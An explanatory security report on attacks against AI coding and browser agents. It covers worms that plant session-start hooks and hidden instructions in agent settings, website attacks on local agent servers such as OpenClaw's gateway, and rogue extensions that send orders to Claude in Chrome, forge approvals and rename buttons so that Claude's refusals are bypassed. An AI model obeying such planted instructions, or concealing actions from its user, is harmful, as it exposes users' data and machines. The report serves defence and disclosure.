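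An organisation that does not need unattended runs can forbid them. By early 2026, both Claude Code and Gemini CLI could read a settings file from a system folder that only an administrator can change, and that file could disable the mode that approves everything. The converter could not undo this with Ana's ordinary permissions. These settings are meant mainly for companies that manage their employees' computers. Ana manages her own, so she would have to know about the file and create it.

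### Code that runs when a session starts

The second method uses a hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set point. A session-start hook runs when the user opens the agent. Developers use these hooks to prepare a project, load credentials or check that their tools are the right versions. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, hooks are entries in a settings file.

Suppose the converter adds an entry to that file on Ana's laptop. The next time she opens her coding agent, the software reads the list of hooks and runs the converter's command along with her own. The file doesn't record who wrote each entry, and the software treats every command in it as one Ana chose, without checking further. Any program that can write to the file, including another agent, can make this change.

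The agent's software runs the hook's command directly, so the model cannot refuse it. The usual permission prompts do not help either, because they cover actions that the model proposes. An attacker who found the Nx method unreliable would have good reason to prefer a hook.

Tenable found this technique in Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, PyPI (the equivalent registry for Python) and other software registries. A worm is malware that copies itself to new victims without further work by its operator. Mini Shai-Hulud searches the user's home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex, Cline, Aider and other tools. Where the settings support hooks, it adds a session-start hook without removing the user's own hooks. The agent keeps working normally, so the user has little reason to look at the settings.

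Some tools also read text files with standing instructions for the model, such as a project's preferred coding style. The worm adds instructions to these files for the model to run the malicious program without mentioning it to the user. This is prompt injection, so it is less dependable than a hook. Endor Labs, a software security company, describes another form of tampering, in which malicious npm packages added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, then used prompt injection to manipulate the agent.

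Tenable argues that agents' settings are unusually attractive to attackers because developers accept the files as harmless configuration, software runs commands from them automatically, and models treat text in them as authoritative. Tenable says no other class of file has all three properties. But an attack through hooks requires only the first two, which other developer tools also have. Code editors, for example, can run a command when the user opens a folder. The third property matters for the instruction files, which can influence everything the agent writes in a project.

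A hook gives the converter a way to come back after it is removed, though no new access, since the converter already runs as Ana. Ana might delete the malicious program and change her passwords, but a remaining hook could start another copy that steals the new ones. Hooks also help malware spread, because a project can carry its own agent settings. If the converter adds a hook to a shared project, its command may run on the computer of anyone who downloads that project and opens it in an agent.

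### Miasma

Attackers used shared projects this way on a large scale in June 2026 with the Miasma worm. It was based on Mini Shai-Hulud, whose source code the criminal group TeamPCP had published in May. According to Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model*, the campaign began with an infostealer. A Red Hat employee's GitHub login and session cookie appeared in stolen logs on 13 April, about seven weeks before attackers used the account. On 1 June they published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages, which developers normally downloaded at least 80,000 times a week.

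The next wave hit npm on 3 June. Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, counted 57 packages and more than 286 malicious versions, published in under two hours. Anyone who installed one of them ran the worm, which collected logins for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It used the npm tokens to infect other packages that the victim could publish, and the GitHub tokens to add agent settings, with hooks and hidden instructions, to the victim's projects.

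SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a parallel attack that skipped npm altogether. Someone pushed the same change to five of one developer's projects within 49 seconds. The change had a routine title about updating dependencies, but it updated none. It added one malicious program and five ways to start it:

- session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI
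- a rule telling Cursor's agent to run the program
- a task that the editor VS Code runs when the user opens the folder
- an altered command for running the project's tests

Downloading an affected project was safe, according to SafeDep, but opening it in one of these tools could run the worm. The VS Code task did not involve an AI agent. Running commands that arrive with other people's projects is an older weakness of developer tools, but agents have given attackers more places to put such commands.

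SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the planted hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The true number is probably higher, because the search covers only each repository's default branch. One of the repositories belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The attacker changed it using a contributor's stolen token and dated the change to 2020 to make it less noticeable. On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, in an automated sweep that Tenable says took 105 seconds.

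These figures count repositories, not victims. A popular project might have infected hundreds of people before its owner noticed, while an abandoned one might have infected nobody. The 73 are the repositories GitHub disabled, and they may include some that the worm never altered. The best measure of how well the method works would be the number of developers whose agents ran a planted hook, but nobody appears to have published that count.

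The number of agents at risk is also uncertain. On 9 June an unknown person published what they claimed was Miasma's full source code. Dataminr found 15 AI coding tools in the code's target lists, but by then the confirmed attacks had planted files for only three agents: Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The author's notes describe several other parts of the worm as broken or untested, so it may not have been able to attack all 15 tools successfully.

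Miasma's main change was to target more tools. SafeDep, for example, found that an earlier version had planted files for Claude Code and VS Code, and that the June version added Gemini CLI and Cursor. Tenable called the campaign's tampering with agents' settings a new technique, but Dataminr says that Mini Shai-Hulud had already done something similar, and Tenable's own analysis in July found session-start hooks in both worms.

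Miasma's victims also had to clean up in the right order. Tenable advises developers to replace their GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package, because the worm needs those tokens to spread. But the published source code includes a script that checks whether the victim has cancelled the stolen token and, if so, starts destroying data. Dataminr therefore warns against changing credentials before removing the worm's hooks and other startup methods. Uninstalling the malicious package does not remove the hooks. Waiting to replace the token leaves it usable for longer, so the cleanup has to be quick.

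### Protecting the settings

The most complete remedy available for hook tampering is to keep the settings in a file that only an administrator can change, so the user's own programs cannot alter them. The file must also block hooks from other places, or the converter could put its command in Ana's personal settings or in one of her projects. By early 2026, an administrator could configure Claude Code to ignore all hooks except those the organisation had approved. Developers could then no longer add their own hooks, so a company would need a way to review and approve useful ones.

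Signed settings would be more flexible. The agent would accept a settings file only if it had a valid cryptographic signature, which any edit by malware would invalidate. As with signed login requests, this works only if malware cannot use the key, for example because a security chip requires Ana's fingerprint for each signature. It is not clear that any widely used coding agent requires signatures on a user's settings.

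Companies can get part of the same benefit for shared projects. Tenable recommends storing a fingerprint of each agent settings file and checking it before any automated job uses an AI model. If the file has changed, the job stops until someone reviews it. Tenable also recommends that a second person approve any change to these files, as many teams already require for changes to their build systems. These checks would catch a hook in a project's repository, but not one in Ana's home folder, which nobody else reviews.

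For an individual user, the most practical protection may be an alert. The agent could keep a record of the hooks that Ana has approved and show her any new or changed command before running it. In July 2026 Tenable wrote that monitoring for malicious session-start hooks was not widely deployed. Claude Code and VS Code ask users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. That helps with a stranger's project, but many of Miasma's targets were established projects that developers had trusted for years. An alert about the changed hook would give those developers another chance to notice it, as long as the worm could not also edit the record of approved hooks.

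## Why can a web page reach an agent that listens only on the local machine?

A web page may be able to send messages to an agent that is already running on Ana's laptop, even though it cannot start a program there or add a hook to the agent's settings. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers showed that malicious websites could send messages to Claude Code's extensions for code editors, a tool for testing MCP servers, and OpenClaw. Listening only on the local machine was not enough protection, because the user's browser runs on that machine too.

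### Why agents listen on the loopback address

A local agent often consists of several programs that exchange messages. Claude Code runs in a terminal, and its code editor extension reports which files are open and what text the programmer has selected. OpenClaw has a central program called the gateway, which keeps the settings, manages conversations with the model and passes messages to and from chat apps. The user controls the gateway through a web dashboard, a command-line program or a companion app.

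A server on the loopback address is a convenient way to connect these programs because almost any software, including a browser, can communicate with it. A server that listens only on this address, 127.0.0.1, also keeps out other computers. If Ana works in a café, a stranger on the same Wi-Fi cannot connect to it. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) mentions a flaw called NeighborJack, in which MCP servers listen beyond the loopback address and other devices on the local network can attack them.

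When Ana opens a recipe site, her browser downloads the site's code and runs it on her laptop. If that code requests a connection to 127.0.0.1, the browser opens one, and the agent's server receives a connection from the loopback address, just as it would from Ana's editor. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) traces the OpenClaw flaw to the assumption that any loopback connection must come from software the user chose to install.

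### What the same-origin policy leaves open

The same-origin policy covers local servers as well as websites. If the recipe site's code sends an ordinary web request to a server on the laptop, the browser withholds the reply unless the server returns a Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) header that permits the site to read it. The browser asks the server for permission before sending some requests, but it sends simpler ones immediately and only withholds the reply.

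An attacker may not need to read the response if the request itself changes something. Rapid7, a security company, describes an OpenClaw flaw that let a malicious site stop the browser OpenClaw controlled, or open tabs and alter cookies in it. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has rejected such requests when they carry another site's address.

WebSockets leave a larger gap. A WebSocket begins as a web request that asks the server to switch to a two-way connection. Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that browsers do not apply CORS to this request. They do not ask the server for permission in advance or check its reply for a permission header. If the server accepts, the page can send messages and read the answers.

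The browser sends the server an Origin header, which names the site whose code asked for the connection. The server can use it to refuse connections from other sites, but according to Luz most WebSocket servers never check it. The header is good evidence when it comes from a normal browser, because a page's code cannot change it. But a native program, one that runs directly on the operating system, can put any address there or leave the header out.

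The server also has to compare the requesting site's whole address with the addresses it allows. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis from Nijmegen, cites ASUS driver software that accepted any site whose name contained the name of ASUS's driver site. An attacker could pass the check with a longer name that included it.

"Local" can describe a connection's network address or the origin of the code that opened it. The recipe site's connection is local only in the first sense, because it comes from 127.0.0.1 but a remote site supplied the code. A server that checks only the network address cannot distinguish this connection from one opened by Ana's editor.

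### Two servers that accepted anyone

In the simplest version of the flaw, the local server requires no proof of identity. Two cases emerged in 2025, and both are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

CVE-2025-52882 affected Claude Code's extensions for VS Code, related editors such as Cursor, and the JetBrains editors. Each extension started a WebSocket server for Claude Code, but the server accepted connections from any client. Its port number varied, but this gave little protection because a web page could try many ports until it found the server.

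According to *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious page could read any file the extension could open in VS Code and editors based on it, and see which files the user was editing. It could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, it could get only the list of open files, the user's text selections and a list of syntax errors.

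Without the user installing anything, a page could have read files containing the same plaintext logins that infostealers collect. Datadog Security Labs recorded a demonstration in which a website read a test file from a researcher's machine.

Anthropic released a patch on 13 June 2025. Datadog compared the code before and after and found that the extension now requires a token for every connection. The token is in a lock file on the user's disk, where Claude Code can read it. The recipe site cannot present the token because it cannot read files on Ana's disk. Her file converter can read them, so the patch protects much less against malware.

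CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The tool has a client, which the developer uses, and a proxy, which starts the servers under test. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the client and the proxy. Oligo Security describes how a malicious website could use this to run any command on a developer's machine. The flaw is more severe than the one in Claude Code, with a score of 9.4 out of 10 compared with 8.8. It was reported in March 2025 and fixed on 13 June, the same day as the Claude Code patch.

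Van Ieperen notes that attackers could also reach MCP Inspector through DNS rebinding. It gets around the same-origin policy for ordinary web requests. The attacker's domain name first resolves to the attacker's server, which delivers a page. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that the name resolves to an address on the victim's machine or network. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read its replies. A token stops this attack too, because rebinding does not give the page the token.

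### How a website could take over OpenClaw

OpenClaw's gateway required clients to authenticate with either a long random token or a password the user had chosen. In February 2026 Oasis Security, which sells identity and access software, reported that a website could still take over an agent if its user had picked a weak password. The flaw, which the press called "ClawJacked", depended on three exemptions, each meant for the user's own software.

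Each client told the gateway its type, such as the dashboard, the command-line program or a phone app. The gateway checked the Origin header only for the dashboard and the web chat, because the other types do not normally run in a browser. But it could not confirm the type, so a web page could claim to be the command-line program and skip the check, even though the browser had sent the site's real address in the header.

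The gateway normally allowed ten password attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that limit. By default, it exempted loopback connections, which come from the same machine, and did not count or record their failed attempts. In the laboratory, Luz made more than 300 guesses a second from code running in a browser page.

A new device normally triggered a pairing prompt that the user had to approve, but the gateway automatically approved devices that connected over loopback. A page that had guessed the password could therefore register as a trusted device without Ana seeing anything.

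The exemptions made some sense for native programs. A command-line program has no web origin to check, and a user who has just installed a companion app on the same laptop may not want to approve it again. The mistake was to grant exemptions based on a network address and the client's description of itself.

Once connected, the page had administrator-level access to the gateway. It could read past conversations, send the agent new tasks, edit its memory files and schedule jobs. The gateway removed secrets from its configuration before sending it to a client, so the page could not download the API keys directly, but it could tell the agent to search the user's Slack messages for keys. Luz also lists functions for running commands on connected devices and for changing which commands need approval.

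Oasis calls the result equivalent to full compromise of a typical developer's computer. Its researchers demonstrated part of this by guessing a password from an unrelated website, connecting with full permissions and exchanging messages with the agent. The rest of the claim follows from the functions available to an administrator, though each device's own security policy could still block some commands.

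OpenClaw's advisory in OSV, *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional". An attack could work only if the user opened a malicious page, the gateway was in password mode, and the password was guessable. Oasis's headline claim that any website could take control leaves out the last two conditions. Neither account gives the share of users who had chosen a password instead of a token, so the number of people at risk is unknown.

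There is no public sign that criminals used the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". This evidence is limited because the gateway did not log failed password guesses from the loopback address, so a victim would have found little in the logs to show that a website had been guessing.

### Why the password mattered

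At 300 guesses a second, trying every password on a list of 100,000 takes 333 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, and Ana could easily leave a recipe open for that long.

If the gateway had applied its usual limit and every ten guesses had led to a five-minute lockout, the same list would have caused 10,000 lockouts, lasting nearly 35 days in total.

| What the attacker tries | At 300 guesses a second | At ten guesses per five-minute lockout |
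|---|---|---|
| 100 common passwords | A third of a second | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 passwords | 33 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 passwords | 5.6 minutes | 35 days |
| Every possible 128-bit token | About 4 × 10²⁸ years | About 3 × 10³² years |

The lockout figures somewhat overstate the protection. An attacker who stayed just within ten guesses a minute might avoid the lockouts and finish the longest list in about a week, if Ana kept the page open all that time. A limit also does little to protect someone whose password is among the hundred most common.

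A random token does not need the limit. Even at a trillion guesses a second, trying all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit token would take about 10¹⁹ years. Luz writes that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance" at the speed Oasis achieved, which is true of passwords on attackers' lists. Guessing eight lower-case letters picked at random could take up to 22 years at that speed, but most people do not pick letters at random, which is a good reason for the software to generate the secret.

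### The fix

OpenClaw released a fix within a day of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections regardless of the client type they report. It limits password guesses from browser pages even when they arrive from the loopback address, and it no longer silently pairs browser clients other than its own dashboard. These changes apply only to browsers, so a native program may still be exempt from the limit on guesses. But a native program running under Ana's account could read the gateway token from OpenClaw's configuration file instead of guessing the password.

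The fix is in version 2026.2.25, as Oasis and OpenClaw's advisory state. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, incorrectly gives 2026.2.26. The release notes for 2026.2.25, copied in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.25*, describe all three changes and credit Luz's account for the report. The confusion may have arisen because OpenClaw's version numbers look like dates, and 2026.2.24 was still the newest published version on 26 February.

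The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2026-32025, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* credits Luz's account under that number. Some reports instead use CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to an earlier flaw. In that flaw, OpenClaw took a gateway address from a web link and automatically sent its token there, according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the earlier flaw, so a user who looked up the wrong number could stop updating too early.

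Researchers soon found other ways around the same protections. According to a March advisory recorded in OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), browser connections could bypass the origin check when OpenClaw relied on a separate proxy to authenticate users. In April, GCVE (2026) reported a flaw that let attackers get around the limit on password guesses by sending fake device tokens. A gateway that accepts several kinds of client and proof of identity has to apply its checks in every case, and OpenClaw's developers had missed some.

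### Browsers begin to ask

Browser makers can protect users of many local programs at once, including programs whose developers never fix the problem. An earlier proposal, Private Network Access, required a local server to signal that it accepted requests from public sites. This caused compatibility problems, and it could not stop a site from communicating with a local program that was working with it, because the program could opt in.

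The newer standard, Local Network Access, sorts addresses into three groups: public addresses, local addresses such as a home printer's, and loopback addresses on the user's own device. When a public site tries to reach a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference for web developers, describes separate permissions for the local network and for loopback. Ana can therefore let a site find her printer without also letting it contact her coding agent.

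A privacy scandal appears to have sped up adoption of the new standard. In June 2025 researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had been linking people's web browsing to their identities in Android apps. Tracking code on websites sent identifiers to the companies' apps through the phone's loopback address. Days later, Google announced that Chrome would ship the standard.

Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, in October 2025, but at first it did not cover WebSockets. When Oasis published its findings the following February, a page in Chrome could still open a WebSocket to the OpenClaw gateway without a prompt. A week earlier, Google's engineers had proposed extending the prompt to WebSockets in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), after delaying the change several times to give developers time to prepare. They found that roughly 0.1% of page loads involved a WebSocket to a local or loopback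 address, and they tested the restriction on half of Chrome beta users.

The restriction arrived in Chrome 147 in April 2026, for desktop computers and Android phones. It does not cover WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages within the app. Sites could also have avoided the restriction through Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads, but a more recent change listed on Chrome Platform Status, Google's record of browser features, extends the check to it.

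Firefox began rolling out its own prompt in version 147, in January 2026, and the prompt covered WebSockets from the start. As of late February, it was on by default only for people who had set tracking protection to Strict, so most Firefox users did not yet have it. Safari had no prompt at that time, but it already blocked pages loaded over HTTPS from opening an unencrypted WebSocket, even to the loopback address. That rule does not cover pages loaded without encryption. Apple has said it intends to support the new standard.

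### What a prompt cannot stop

Ana may click "Allow", because the prompt asks about a technical matter many people have never considered, and honest sites trigger it too. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 popular websites and found dozens that tried to contact the visitor's own machine. Many, including the sites of McGill University and the engineering association IEEE, were checking for bots. Others were trying to reach their own programs or contained addresses a developer had forgotten to remove. The thesis warns that people who see too many unexplained prompts may start accepting all of them.

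Some of these requests are necessary. For example, some login services contact a program on the user's computer to confirm who is signing in. But the loopback permission is not limited to one program. If Ana grants it to a site so that its login helper works, the site's code can also try her coding agent's port. Any advertising or analytics code that the site runs directly in its pages gets the same access. The agent is still safe if it requires a random token, so the prompt should supplement authentication rather than replace it.

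A site can also get information past the prompt if a program on the machine is helping it. When a browser starts an encrypted connection, its first message contains the server's name, which could include a short identifier. Van Ieperen found that Chrome 144 did not show the prompt if the attempt to set up encryption then failed, but by that point the program had already received the name. A test version of Firefox did show the prompt, but sent the message even when the user clicked "Block". The thesis recommends that browsers ask the user before sending any such message.

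This gap matters mainly for tracking, because the message travels in only one direction and an ordinary agent would discard it as a failed connection. A hostile program on the laptop could turn the message into a command for the agent, but the operator of that program could already send it commands over the internet.

DNS rebinding may be a more direct threat. The prompt stops the traditional form, but near the end of the project van Ieperen learned of a newer version that opens the local address in a new window. The standard did not yet cover this version, though the user might notice the window. A server that requires a token would also refuse these requests from the attacker.

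The browser's prompt does not affect connections made outside the browser. Ana's file converter can connect to 127.0.0.1 directly, with no Origin header or a false one, and she will not see a prompt.

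## Can one browser extension give orders to another that is an agent?

If an agent is a browser extension, other extensions may be able to reach it without connecting to a local port, so the browser's new permission prompt does not apply. Between December 2025 and July 2026, three security companies found ways for outside code to give orders to Claude in Chrome. A fourth company used one extension to take control of AI assistants in five products from different developers. These were all demonstrations, and the researchers reported no real attacks.

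### How Chrome separates extensions

Chrome runs each extension in its own environment, so Ana's coupon finder cannot read her browser agent's storage or type in the side panel where she gives the agent tasks. Unit 42 describes a hierarchy in which extensions rank above web pages. An extension may change the pages it has permission for, but it is not allowed to command another extension or the browser itself.

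Some extensions need to receive messages from outside. For example, Anthropic's website, claude.ai, can start practice tasks in Claude in Chrome for new users. Chrome's externally_connectable setting lets a developer list the websites and other extensions that may send messages to an extension. With each message, Chrome also gives the receiving extension the sender's ID if the sender is an extension, or its address if it is a web page.

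Chrome normally runs an extension's content scripts in an "isolated world", where a script can see and change the page but keeps its variables separate from the page's, and where its messages carry its extension's ID. A developer can instead have Chrome run the script in the "main world", as part of the page. The script then has the page's origin, and any message it sends to another extension appears to come from the website.

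An origin therefore identifies a site but not the author of the code running there. On most sites this hardly matters, because an extension that can change a page can already do most of what the site's own code can do. But Claude in Chrome accepts messages from claude.ai and not from other sites. If the coupon finder can run a script on claude.ai, it can send messages that look like Anthropic's.

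### ShadowPrompt

The first problem researchers found with this channel did not require a malicious extension. Koi, which sells tools for managing browser extensions, discovered that Claude in Chrome accepted messages containing a prompt and passed it to Claude as if the user had written it. Anthropic had built this feature for the practice tasks. The agent accepted the messages from claude.ai and all its subdomains. On one of these subdomains, a supplier called Arkose Labs hosted the code for its CAPTCHA tests, which check that a visitor is human.

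An old version of the Arkose code was still online and had a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, which lets an outsider run their own code in a page. The old version accepted messages from any website and treated text in them as web code. A malicious site could load the Arkose page in an invisible frame, run code there and send Claude a prompt, without the user doing anything more than visiting the site.

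Koi called the attack ShadowPrompt. In Koi's demonstration, a website stole a token that gave lasting access to a Google user's email, files and contacts. More than three million people used the extension at the time of Koi's report.

Koi told Anthropic about the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepted messages only from claude.ai itself, and Koi found that the attack no longer worked. Anthropic later reopened the report because people with older versions were still exposed. Arkose Labs fixed its own flaw on 19 February.

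The new check blocked prompts from other websites and from subdomains of claude.ai, but the agent still accepted any prompt from claude.ai itself, including one sent by another extension's script running there.

### ClaudeBleed

In April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, used that remaining route in an attack it called ClaudeBleed. Its test extension declared no permissions and had only a content script that ran as part of claude.ai. The extension used Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy source code from a private GitHub project. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

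Although described as having "no permissions", the extension still had to name claude.ai as a site where its script would run, and Chrome normally warns users about such access when they install an extension. But the warning would mention only an AI website, while the agent could reach the user's email, files and source code. An extension that already had permission for every site would gain less from directing the agent, because it could read the user's email itself.

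Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. LayerX found that the next version, 1.0.70, released on 6 May, still contained this part. Anthropic had instead added approval prompts in the side panel, where another extension's script cannot click.

The prompts did not appear if the user had chosen "Act without asking" mode. LayerX also found a way to open a separate panel that skipped the prompts even when the user had chosen "Ask before acting". The agent still could not tell who had sent an order. Anthropic did not respond to a reporter's questions about the research and the fix, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*.

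### Approvals that fit any question

Even before the May update, Claude asked for confirmation of some sensitive actions, such as sending email. LayerX got past these requests by repeatedly sending a general message of agreement, and Claude eventually went ahead even when it had asked for a more specific answer.

Suppose the agent asks Ana whether it may send a draft contract to a client. Her "yes" shows consent to that email only if the software links the answer to the draft and recipient she saw. If the software records only that the user agreed, the same answer can approve whatever action is waiting. An attacker then does not need to know what the agent asked or when.

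Claude also accepted orders and approvals through the same channel, and ClaudeBleed exploited this: an extension that could send an order could approve it too. The May update separated the two by moving the approval button to the side panel, which was an improvement for people who kept the prompts on. LayerX also recommends tying each approval to one action and accepting it only once.

### Changing what the agent sees

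Claude still refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around this by changing the page's text, structure and appearance in screenshots, which Claude uses to decide what to click and which a script in the page can alter. LayerX removed words that marked content as sensitive and gave the file-sharing button a harmless name. It then asked Claude to press the renamed button, which still shared the file.

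People can fall for false labels too, but here the attacker wrote both the label and the request, so the two matched. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told CyberScoop that this manipulation was the most sophisticated part of the attack. Sharma argued that it shows why companies cannot protect agents by monitoring prompts alone. A request to press a harmless-sounding button contains little that a monitor could flag.

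However, a script normally has to run in Google Drive's own pages to rename a button there, and an extension with that much access could often press the button itself. LayerX's test is therefore good evidence that a false label can mislead Claude, but weaker evidence that an attacker gains much by using one. The method could be more useful to the owner of a hostile website, who already controls every label on its pages.

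A rule enforced outside the model would not depend on the button's label. For example, if Google's servers blocked sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, they would do so however the button was labelled on Ana's screen.

### The forged click

In May Anthropic also stopped accepting free-form prompts from claude.ai's pages, so a rogue extension could no longer write its own prompts. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises, three involved DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three worked with the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

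Manifold found that another extension could still start the nine tasks. Claude in Chrome runs a content script on claude.ai that starts a task when the user clicks a certain button. Another extension's script can add such a button to the page and simulate a click on it. Browsers label each click with a flag called isTrusted, which is true if the user clicked and false if a script created the click. Claude's content script did not check the flag. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that limiting requests to nine tasks did not restrict who could make them.

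Manifold demonstrated the forged click by running code in the browser's developer console on claude.ai, not from a second extension. But an extension's content script can change the page and simulate clicks in the same way, so the difference matters little. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, which Anthropic released on 7 July, and confirmed that the check was missing.

In "Ask before acting" mode, then the default, a forged click loaded the task into the side panel, but Claude could not read the user's email until the user approved. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

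Even without the approval step, the attacker could not change the wording of the task, and Claude worked in a panel that other extensions cannot read. The attacker could still cause unwanted changes. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes a task in which Claude looks for promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links. An attacker might do more harm by adding prompt injection, first sending the user an email with hidden instructions and then using a forged click to make Claude open the mailbox. The published accounts do not describe a test of this combination.

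The approval step may now protect fewer people because the documented default, which has apparently changed since July, is "Automatically approve". It is unclear whether a forged Gmail task would still wait for the user's approval in that mode.

Manifold also found that the side panel took its permission mode from its own web address. If the address included a certain setting, the panel skipped all permission checks and showed a red warning only after the session started. In July only Claude's own extension could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to use it. Anthropic may therefore have closed LayerX's route to an unrestricted panel but kept the design that made it possible.

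Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classified the panel problem as informational, because only its own extension set the permission mode. Anthropic marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, but the code Manifold had criticised was unchanged a month later.

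There was still no patch on 14 July. In late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), Anthropic made the agent generally available on all paid plans, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Those defences may not stop a forged click, because it starts one of Anthropic's own prompts and contains no suspicious text. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since added the missing check.

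### Can the agent identify the sender?

Manifold proposes adding one line of code that checks a click's isTrusted property and rejects simulated clicks. This would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but isTrusted shows only that the user clicked, not what they thought the button did. A rogue extension could still place the real button invisibly over something Ana wants to click, which is known as clickjacking.

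LayerX suggests that the agent accept messages only from approved extensions, which Chrome can identify by their IDs, and not from whole websites. Claude.ai could then no longer start tasks directly, so Anthropic would have to drop or rebuild that feature. LayerX also suggests signed requests or tokens between the website and the agent. A token is less useful here than on a local port, because a script running as part of claude.ai can usually read or use whatever the site's own code can.

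A more dependable design would let users start tasks only from the agent's own side panel, where other extensions cannot run scripts. The website could still suggest a task, but Ana would have to start it in the panel. This would add a step for new users, but it would remove most of what another extension gains by running code on claude.ai.

Chrome also lets administrators name websites where extensions may not run scripts, so an employer could block other extensions from running scripts on claude.ai. Anthropic cannot impose this restriction on its customers' browsers.

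### Assistants built into the browser

Browser makers have made similar mistakes with their own assistants. Google's Gemini panel in Chrome loads the Gemini website and gives it powers that ordinary websites lack, such as reading local files and taking screenshots. Chrome deliberately lets extensions modify the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. Unit 42 found that an extension could also modify it inside the panel, and so gain the panel's powers.

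The extension used declarativeNetRequest, a permission that ad blockers use to intercept and change web traffic. Once the user had opened the Gemini panel, the extension could switch on the camera and microphone without consent, read local files and take screenshots of other tabs. It could also show a fake login page in the panel, which users would probably trust as part of Chrome. Unit 42 reported the flaw in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

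Forever Security, an endpoint security company, extended the method to four more products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), all five products have a browser component that can see the screen or take actions, and that accepts commands from one trusted website. The attacking extension put its own code into that website and sent commands from there.

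| Product | Could the extension direct the agent? | Other access it gained | Official severity score | Reward to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots | 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Local files, browsing history, screenshots | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | None of these | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None of these | None | $900 |
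| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None of these | None | $600 |

Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given the agent broad powers. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, because their makers fixed the flaws and both flaws have CVE entries. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account.

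The scores and rewards show little agreement about how serious these attacks are. The Edge flaw let an extension direct an agent in the user's logged-in browser, yet it scored only 4.2. Manifold gave its forged-click attack 7.7, although the attack could start only nine tasks and stopped at an approval prompt by default. Part of the disagreement may be over how much it matters that the victim must already have a malicious extension.

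Some other agents lacked even that protection. *MaXSS & Spyder* (Weizman and Bashan, 2026) reported flaws that ordinary websites could exploit in SiderAI and MaxAI, two side-panel agents with more than ten million users between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers and compares them to cross-site scripting and other web flaws that developers spent years learning to prevent.

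Unlike an extension developer, a browser maker decides where other extensions may run. Google could protect the Gemini website from extensions inside Chrome's panel while still letting them change it in ordinary tabs. Anthropic can check messages more carefully, but it depends on Chrome to keep other extensions' code out of claude.ai.

### From the website to the desktop

In a test that Forever Security published in November 2026, an extension on claude.ai gave orders to an agent outside the browser. The test used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature.

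The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes how researchers used a script to ask Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not recognise the package, but agreed after the script sent reassurance in the user's name. The approval prompts appeared in the web page, where the script could click "Allow". The package then opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to show that the researchers could run code on the computer.

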